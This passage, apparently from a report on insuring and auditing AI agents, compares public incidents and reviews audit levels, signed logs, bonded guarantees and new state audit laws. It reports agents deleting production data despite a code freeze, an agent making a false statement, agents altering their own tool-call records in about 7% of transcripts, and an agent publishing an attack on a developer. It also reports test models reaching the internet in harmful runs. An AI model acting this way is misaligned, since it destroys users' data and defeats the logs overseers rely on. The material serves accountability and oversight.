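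Some incidents in such tests happen without any control failing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions one, reported by the British government's AI Security Institute on 4 August, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. A check for isolation would not have applied, and the testers would have needed some other limit on what the model could reach.

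### A certificate that covered something else

Anthropic also has a relevant certificate and has had a serious incident. Its list of voluntary commitments says it has achieved ISO/IEC 42001 certification for its AI management system. The incident doesn't show that the certifying body made a mistake, because the standard covers how a company manages AI, and a well-managed company can still have a supplier with a wrongly configured network.

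A customer would have to read the certificate's scope to learn whether it covered tests run by a partner. Even if it did, an auditor would be more likely to examine how Anthropic chose and supervised the partner than to test the connection. The incidents are a good reason not to treat ISO/IEC 42001 certification as evidence about a particular system, but they don't show how well certificates such as AIUC-1, which require technical tests of the agent, would work.

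### The cases compared

PocketOS appears twice in the table because the deletion and the loss of access to the backups had different causes.

| Case | Type of failure | Control relied on | Configured or learned | Check an outsider could have made | Would a pass have prevented the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, live data | Key with too much access | Instructions; a token believed to manage only domains | Learned; configured, but missing | Find every key within the agent's reach and test it | Yes, if the search had found the token |
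| PocketOS, backups | Backups within reach of the same command | Backup copies | Configured, but badly placed | Ask which keys can delete the backups | Most of it |
| Replit | Instruction used in place of a limit | Code freeze | Learned | Try to change live data during a freeze | Yes for the deletion; no for the false statement |
| Air Canada | Wrong statement within permissions | Written fare policy | Learned | Ask the same question many times | Only if testers had chosen that question |
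| Anthropic's tests | Control missing, and nobody noticed | Network isolation | Configured, but missing | Try to reach the internet from inside | Yes |

An ordinary checklist that accepts "yes" as an answer would probably have missed all five failures. PocketOS had backups and a token it thought was limited, Lemkin had declared a freeze, Air Canada had a policy, and Anthropic's test instructions stated there was no internet access. A checklist that required someone to try the forbidden action would have had a good chance of catching four of the five.

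### Why incidents give no failure rate

These cases are public because they were dramatic, because someone complained or because a company chose to disclose them, so they don't show that such a checklist prevents 80% of losses. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, according to Leib. The Air Canada customer kept evidence of what the chatbot had told him and took the airline to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars. Most people in his position would probably have given up, and some would never have discovered that the answer was wrong.

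Public reports can give a misleading picture of which incidents are most common and most costly. Suppose 10,000 shops use refund agents for a year. Agents delete the databases of two shops, costing each $200,000, and both cases reach the news. Another 2,000 shops lose $500 each through wrongful refunds, and two of those cases become public. Deletions would then be half of the publicly known incidents but only about 0.1% of all incidents, and the wrongful refunds would cost more in total ($1 million against $400,000).

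The public record of incidents probably makes configured controls, and checks of them, look more useful than they are, because it favors losses that are easy to notice. A deleted database is obvious, and a limit on an access key would often have prevented it. A wrong answer or an undeserved refund is easier to miss because it looks like ordinary business, and it is also harder to prevent with a fixed rule.

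The incident record also omits controls that worked. If Crane's token had been limited to domains, the agent would have got an error message and he would have had nothing to post. Marsh McLennan could calculate how strongly an answer was associated with claims because its data included companies that had no incident. From incidents alone, nobody can tell whether companies that restrict their agents' keys have fewer losses than those that don't.

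Even a company with complete records has to decide what to count. In its first review, Anthropic found six harmful runs among 141,006 in which a model could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. It later searched about 481 million records of many kinds and counted seven harmful runs in total, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower because the wider search included a lot of work in which no model was trying to break into anything, not because the models behaved better. Neither rate applies to a customer's agent, which does a different job with different safeguards.

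The law firm Lowenstein Sandler is similarly careful about the disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic, writing that two in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". The disclosures do show that this kind of failure can happen, which is enough reason to add a simple check to a form. Two disclosures are too few to set a price.

To improve the record of incidents, Trout and colleagues propose that insurers build a shared database from public reports and their policyholders' private data. They also propose that governments require companies to disclose severe incidents, and that NIST run a voluntary, anonymous reporting scheme like NASA's for aviation. Compulsory disclosure would mainly add missing large losses to the record. The voluntary scheme could also collect near misses, such as an agent that tried a key and found it blocked, though the companies that report may well be the more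 careful ones.

Calculating an incident rate also requires a count of how much agents are used. An insurer could start by asking all its customers each year, whether or not they made a claim, how many conversations their agents handled, which keys the agents could access and what went wrong.

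## Audits with deeper access, signed records and financial guarantees

An insurer that asks its customers each year what went wrong with their agents still has to trust their answers. Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce this reliance on trust. Auditors could see more of what the model's developer keeps private, agents could leave records that nobody can secretly alter, and an agent's provider could put up money that it would lose if the agent didn't behave as promised.

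### Looking inside the model's developer

The shop rents its model, so its auditor can only query it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors examine the companies that build the most capable models, using information those companies don't publish. The auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and compare what it does with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

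The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident a reader can be in an audit's conclusion. A higher level doesn't mean a safer company, since an auditor could be very confident that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can find | What the auditor can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Practice that differs from the documents; undisclosed systems | $300,000 to $600,000 |
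| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to model internals, samples of training logs, incident and decision records, staff interviews | Careless practice; favourable test results picked from a larger set | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, training data and relevant internal messages; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
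| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; inspection of hardware, unannounced visits and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They thought that with enough investment AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, AAL-3 perhaps in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They call their cost estimates very uncertain. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, and two work for AIUC, so they have an interest in the demand for audits.

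For an underwriter, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 probably matters most. An AAL-1 auditor largely accepts the company's statements. The paper's example of an AAL-1 conclusion is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Like any finite test, that evaluation could have missed something. An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests to confirm that it ran them as described, and uses statistical signatures to check that customers receive the model being audited. This second check would help with version pinning, because the shop currently has to rely on the supplier to say which version answered.

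Deeper access still doesn't give an auditor a failure rate for the refund agent. Full access at AAL-3 would let the auditor look for a backdoor that queries can't reveal, but Brundage and colleagues expect the best available training methods to have unknown weaknesses even then.

Audit findings can also become outdated within days or weeks. The paper proposes that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse automatically when one of them changes materially. No consensus exists yet on how large a change should count.

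### Checking whether a developer follows its own rules

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower exercise, in which an outsider checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The framework sets out how the developer will keep catastrophic risks acceptably low. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, and Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

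These reviews provide evidence that a developer follows its framework, but a developer could follow a weak framework perfectly. Homewood and colleagues leave the question of whether a framework is good enough to a separate kind of review.

Some commitments are also too vague to break. Anthropic's framework stated that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, so a reviewer would find the company compliant whether or not it asked anyone. Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing such clauses with conditions that trigger consultation.

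The paper describes three versions of the review. In the minimalist version, an accounting firm looks at public documents and organisation charts, and the developer announces only that a review took place. The middle version adds internal reports and staff interviews. In the comprehensive version, accountants and technical experts turn the framework into a detailed list of controls, inspect the technical systems every 12 months and publish a summary. The developer also delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. All three versions let a developer say it has had an independent review, so an underwriter needs to ask which one it was.

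### Why one audit can't stand in for the other

PocketOS's agent ran on a model from Anthropic. An audit of Anthropic, however deep, would not have found the token in PocketOS's files or revealed that the backups were stored with the live data. Similarly, an audit of the refund agent's model supplier can't confirm that the shop capped its refunds or restricted the agent's key.

An auditor with full access to the shop can confirm the cap, the key and the log, but can't see how the supplier protects the model from theft or tampering, or how it decides that a new version is ready for release. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to draw a conclusion about a whole system from examining one part.

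Both audits could also go well without anyone testing how this model responds to the shop's customers when it has the shop's instructions and tools. Checking that requires testing the model, instructions and tools together, as AIUC does for its certificates.

### Records that would support a claim

When a loss occurs, the insurer has to find out what happened in one particular run. For a refund sent to the wrong J. Smith, the payment record shows the event. Leung and colleagues argue that an insurer also needs the state of the system at the time, including the instructions, the model version, the material the agent read and the permissions it had. Their standard is that an independent reviewer should be able to make findings without relying on the policyholder's memory or story. They list seven families of evidence:

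| Family of evidence | For the refund agent | Main holder |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and policy | The refund policy and filter settings in force that day | Shop |
| Inputs and context | The customer's email, the order record, anything in the agent's memory | Shop |
| Model and supplier | Model version and settings; the supplier's own changes | Shop for the settings, supplier for the rest |
| Tools and identity | Each tool call, the key it used and what that key allowed | Shop |
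| Human decisions | Approvals, overrides and the response to the incident | Shop |
| Output, action and business effect | The reply, the payment and the change to the order | Shop and payment service |
| Loss and claim | Timeline, calculation of the loss, notices to the insurer | Shop |

Good evidence of what an agent did doesn't show that the agent was well controlled. On the same scale from 0 to 3, Leung and colleagues gave PocketOS and Replit a 2 for evidence but a 0 for enforced limits. Investigators could largely work out how the agents had deleted the data, but nothing had stopped the agents from deleting it. Air Canada scored only 1 for evidence.

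A run record usually needs only to identify the model's version and settings, not preserve the model itself. But if the shop and its supplier disagree about whether the model was defective, someone may need to rerun the old version, which only the supplier can make possible. This is another reason for the contract terms on suppliers' records that Leung and colleagues recommend. Those terms also affect whether an insurer that has paid the shop can recover the money from the supplier. A shop that uses an agent built into someone else's helpdesk software depends on the supplier even more, because it may have only the records that the software lets it export.

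Data-protection law pulls in the other direction. Customers' emails contain names, addresses and sometimes details about health or family. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how much personal data a company may keep and for how long, and it gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances. Leung and colleagues suggest four measures:

- keep only the records needed to reconstruct a loss in the particular use
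- tie the retention period to the deadlines for claims and lawsuits
- replace names and other identifiers with codes, and store the key to the codes separately
- document the legal basis for keeping the records when designing the system

They don't claim that this settles the legal conflict. Replacing names would be easy in the refund agent's order records but harder in the emails. Jane's account of her broken lamp may identify her even without her name, and editing the email might remove the words that misled the agent.

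### What a signature can prove

A log is weak evidence if the company facing the claim can edit it, and the agent itself may also try to interfere with it. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had researched ways to tamper with their transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed, they had altered what their tool calls returned.

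Signed logs make later changes detectable. For each entry, the software calculates a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the data changes, and signs it with a secret key. Each hash also incorporates the previous one. If the shop sends the latest hash to its insurer every evening, it can't later alter or delete an entry from that day without creating a mismatch with the hash the insurer holds.

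A signature doesn't show that a log entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything. If an agent makes a tool return a false result, the log may contain a validly signed copy of it. An auditor still has to check where the recording happens and whether the agent can bypass it.

Hardware attestation is a way to check whether a computer is running the software its owner says it is. A processor with this feature calculates a hash of the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. An outsider compares the signed hash with the hash of the version that auditors examined. If the hash covers the model's weights, a match can show that the supplier ran the pinned model and not a cheaper or newer one. This depends on the chip being genuine, and Brundage and colleagues include destructive testing of hardware samples among the methods for AAL-4.

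Suppose the supplier attests which model is running, the shop signs every log entry, and the agent sends Jane Smith's $80 refund to John Smith. The records would prove that the approved model, with the approved instructions, made the payment. This would help the insurer decide who should bear the loss, but the signatures would not show that the payment was wrong, because a correct refund would be signed in the same way.

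### Putting money behind a promise

Hua and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University combine signed records with an automatic payment. They point out that customers have little recourse when an agent causes harm. The 2025 business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic limit liability to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. After the Replit deletion, the user was offered a refund only at the chief executive's discretion.

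Under their scheme, verifiable agent insurance, an agent's provider makes a promise that a computer can check. Suppose a vendor runs the refund agent on the shop's behalf and promises that every refund will go to the card used for the order. With invented amounts, it would work like this:

1. **Promise:** The vendor writes the rule as code, specifies which tool and data fields it applies to, and sets a payout of $200 for a breach.
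2. **Escrow:** The vendor deposits $10,000 in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out under fixed rules. The contract stores hashes of the promise, so the vendor can't quietly rewrite it.
3. **Records:** Software around the model logs each tool call and approval. After each entry it signs a hash of the log so far and sends it to the shop, and it periodically stores a hash on the blockchain.
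4. **Claim:** The shop notices a refund to another card and files a claim with a deposit, which it loses if the claim fails. The vendor has three days to send the log.
5. **Violation check:** An independent verifier compares the log with the hashes and runs the rule on it.
6. **Payout:** If the agent broke the rule, the contract pays the shop $200 and returns its deposit. It does the same if the vendor sends no log or an altered one.

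The team filed 16 test claims on a live blockchain. In two of them, the provider had deleted a forbidden action from its log before storing any hash on the blockchain. The claim succeeded only when the user had a signed hash of the earlier log. Recording cost less than one cent per session and took under 80 milliseconds per tool call.

Despite its name, the scheme is closer to a performance bond than to insurance, because the provider risks its own money and nobody pools losses across many customers. The payout is also fixed in advance, so $200 would be little help to a shop whose agent had leaked its customer database. Fifty breaches would empty the reserve, and later claimants would have to wait until someone added money. Hua and colleagues offer no method for setting the payout or the reserve. They also acknowledge that a provider could drain the reserve before real customers claim by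 triggering breaches in its own sessions, although the empty reserve would be public and would damage the provider's reputation.

The scheme assumes the provider has installed the recording software on every route to the tools. Even with a financial guarantee, the shop would need an auditor to inspect the configuration and confirm this.

### How many violations the rules caught

Hua and colleagues tested their rules on records from three benchmarks. They first used the records that the benchmarks' software already produced, then changed the software for two of the benchmarks to record important facts as structured data. For example, customers often approve an action somewhere in a chat, where a simple rule can't find the approval. The new version gave the agent a tool for requesting approval of an exact action, and logged the request and the answer in a fixed format.

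| Benchmark | Runs with a violation | Caught with original records | Caught with structured records | False alarms in other runs, with structured records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (prompt injection) | 427 | 399 (93.4%) | Not repeated | 16 of 194 (8.2%), from original records |
| τ³-bench (airline and retail customer service) | 274 | 49 (17.9%) | 164 (59.9%) | 1 of 53 (1.9%) |
| ClawsBench (office work) | 8 | 3 (37.5%) | 3 (37.5%) | 5 of 51 (9.8%) |
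| All | 709 | 451 (63.6%) | 566 (79.8%) | 22 of 298 (7.4%) |

The overall detection rate rose from 63.6% to 79.8%, and the false-alarm rate from 6.7% to 7.4%. Both totals include AgentDojo's original results, and AgentDojo supplied 60% of the violations. Its attacks had specific goals, such as sending money to an attacker, which a list of permitted recipients is well suited to catching. One rule the team describes forbade messages containing the exact phishing link used in the test, which a real provider would not know beforehand.

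The customer-service result is a better guide to the refund agent. Structured records more than tripled detection, which strongly supports designing agents to produce them, but the rules still missed about 40% of the runs with violations. In 81 of the missed runs, someone would have had to judge whether what the agent told the customer came from the customer or the tools. The two models tested were also weak, breaking at least one policy in 274 of 327 runs, so a better model might produce a different mix of violations.

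The labels are uncertain too. Three language models voted on whether each customer-service or office run contained a violation, and two people checked 30 runs of each kind. The people's agreed labels matched the models' in 27 of the customer-service runs and 24 of the office runs. The models found only one of the five violations that the people found in the office sample, so the detection rate for office work means very little.

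Most of the false alarms arose because the relevant information was in ordinary language. One user gave the agent his wife's email address in a message and asked it to send her hotel details. The rule flagged the email because her address wasn't on the structured list of recipients. In other cases, the rule was stricter than a sensible reading of the policy.

A false alarm costs money when the payout is automatic. Suppose the refund agent handles 100,000 conversations a year and 60 contain a violation. Rules that detect 60% of violations would flag 36 of them. If the rules also wrongly flag 2% of the other conversations, about 2,000 harmless conversations would qualify for a payout. Nobody would claim on most of them, but a claimant who discovered the faulty rule could empty the $10,000 reserve with 50 claims.

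### Promises that cannot be written as rules

Hua and colleagues limit the scheme to objective promises, such as "Never send money to account 183509", which excludes promises that require interpretation, such as "never send money to people I don't like". They discuss an agent that reportedly published an article attacking a software developer who had rejected its code. The log could show that the agent published the article, but none of their rules could be used to determine whether it was defamatory.

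The vendor of the refund agent has the same difficulty with Jane, who said her lamp was broken when it wasn't. The vendor could promise to send refunds only to the original card, but a promise to refund only truthful customers would be useless, because the log contains only what Jane wrote. General-purpose tools create another gap, because a rule can require a person to approve the exact command an agent sends to a computer but can't establish what the command did.

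When a promise is precise enough for this scheme, the payment service can often enforce it in advance. Blocking a refund to the wrong card is better than collecting $200 afterwards. The guarantee is most useful to a customer who can't inspect the vendor's controls, because the vendor has to pay if it described them incorrectly.

### What the new laws require

Of the three American states with laws on frontier developers (California, Illinois and New York), only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its law, SB 315, applies to large frontier developers, broadly the big companies that build the most capable models. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later.

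Each developer must then hire an auditor every year to check compliance with the law's requirements for its safety framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The framework covers catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance and the developer's own use of its models, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law also sets rules on auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. The audit will therefore resemble a compulsory compliance review. It won't cover the shop, and an insurer won't learn from it how the refund agent treats customers.

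California's governor signed SB 813 in September 2026. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must set up a system for approving "independent verification organizations", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The audits the law describes examine the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. They could cover businesses that use AI as well as developers, but the law explicitly makes them voluntary. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed an approved standard counts as relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

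The governor signed AB 1405 at the same time. According to CIO Dive, it creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. A shop could use the registry to choose an auditor, but an auditor's registration doesn't measure the quality of a particular agent.

### Cost, secrecy and the auditor's independence

A supplier can pay for one audit that all its customers rely on, so a shop that pays $6,000 a year for insurance doesn't need to buy a $300,000 audit it can't afford. If 10,000 businesses relied on a $1 million audit, the cost would be $100 each. The shop's own controls need a separate check, but using a test account and searching the payment records costs much less than an audit. Cost is a bigger problem for small developers. Homewood and colleagues accept that reviews may be too expensive for them, and suggest cheaper versions and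 an internal review beforehand. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to lower costs, though they think auditors may need to spend more on computing as the risks grow.

Developers also worry that auditors might leak confidential information. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a wrong setting during a compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's customer data. The researchers suggest dividing the work so that no reviewer sees everything, logging which files each reviewer opens and keeping the most sensitive documents in a secure room. They add that reviews can improve security by finding such weaknesses before attackers do.

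Software may also help by letting an evaluator test a model while protecting both the model and the test questions. Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute have tried such software, but Brundage and colleagues note that the trials have so far involved only small systems that weren't in commercial use.

The objection that auditors depend on the companies they audit is harder to answer. California's SB 813 lets a company pay its own auditor at market rates but forbids any payment that depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues support that ban but consider it insufficient, since an auditor may still expect to lose the next contract if its report is harsh. For AAL-3, they want someone other than the audited company to pay. They also propose waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, and a non-profit body to supervise auditors under government-approved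 standards. Homewood and colleagues reply that auditors also have a reputation to protect, because companies tend to hire firms that others trust.

Few firms have all the necessary skills. Homewood and colleagues rate the four largest accounting firms high on experience with compliance reviews but low on knowledge of AI, and rate evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research the opposite way. A developer could hire one of each, but it may then be unclear which firm is responsible for a mistake. Illinois developers will need their first auditors in 2028. If only a few firms are qualified by then, each may depend heavily on a few large clients, which would make its independence harder to protect.
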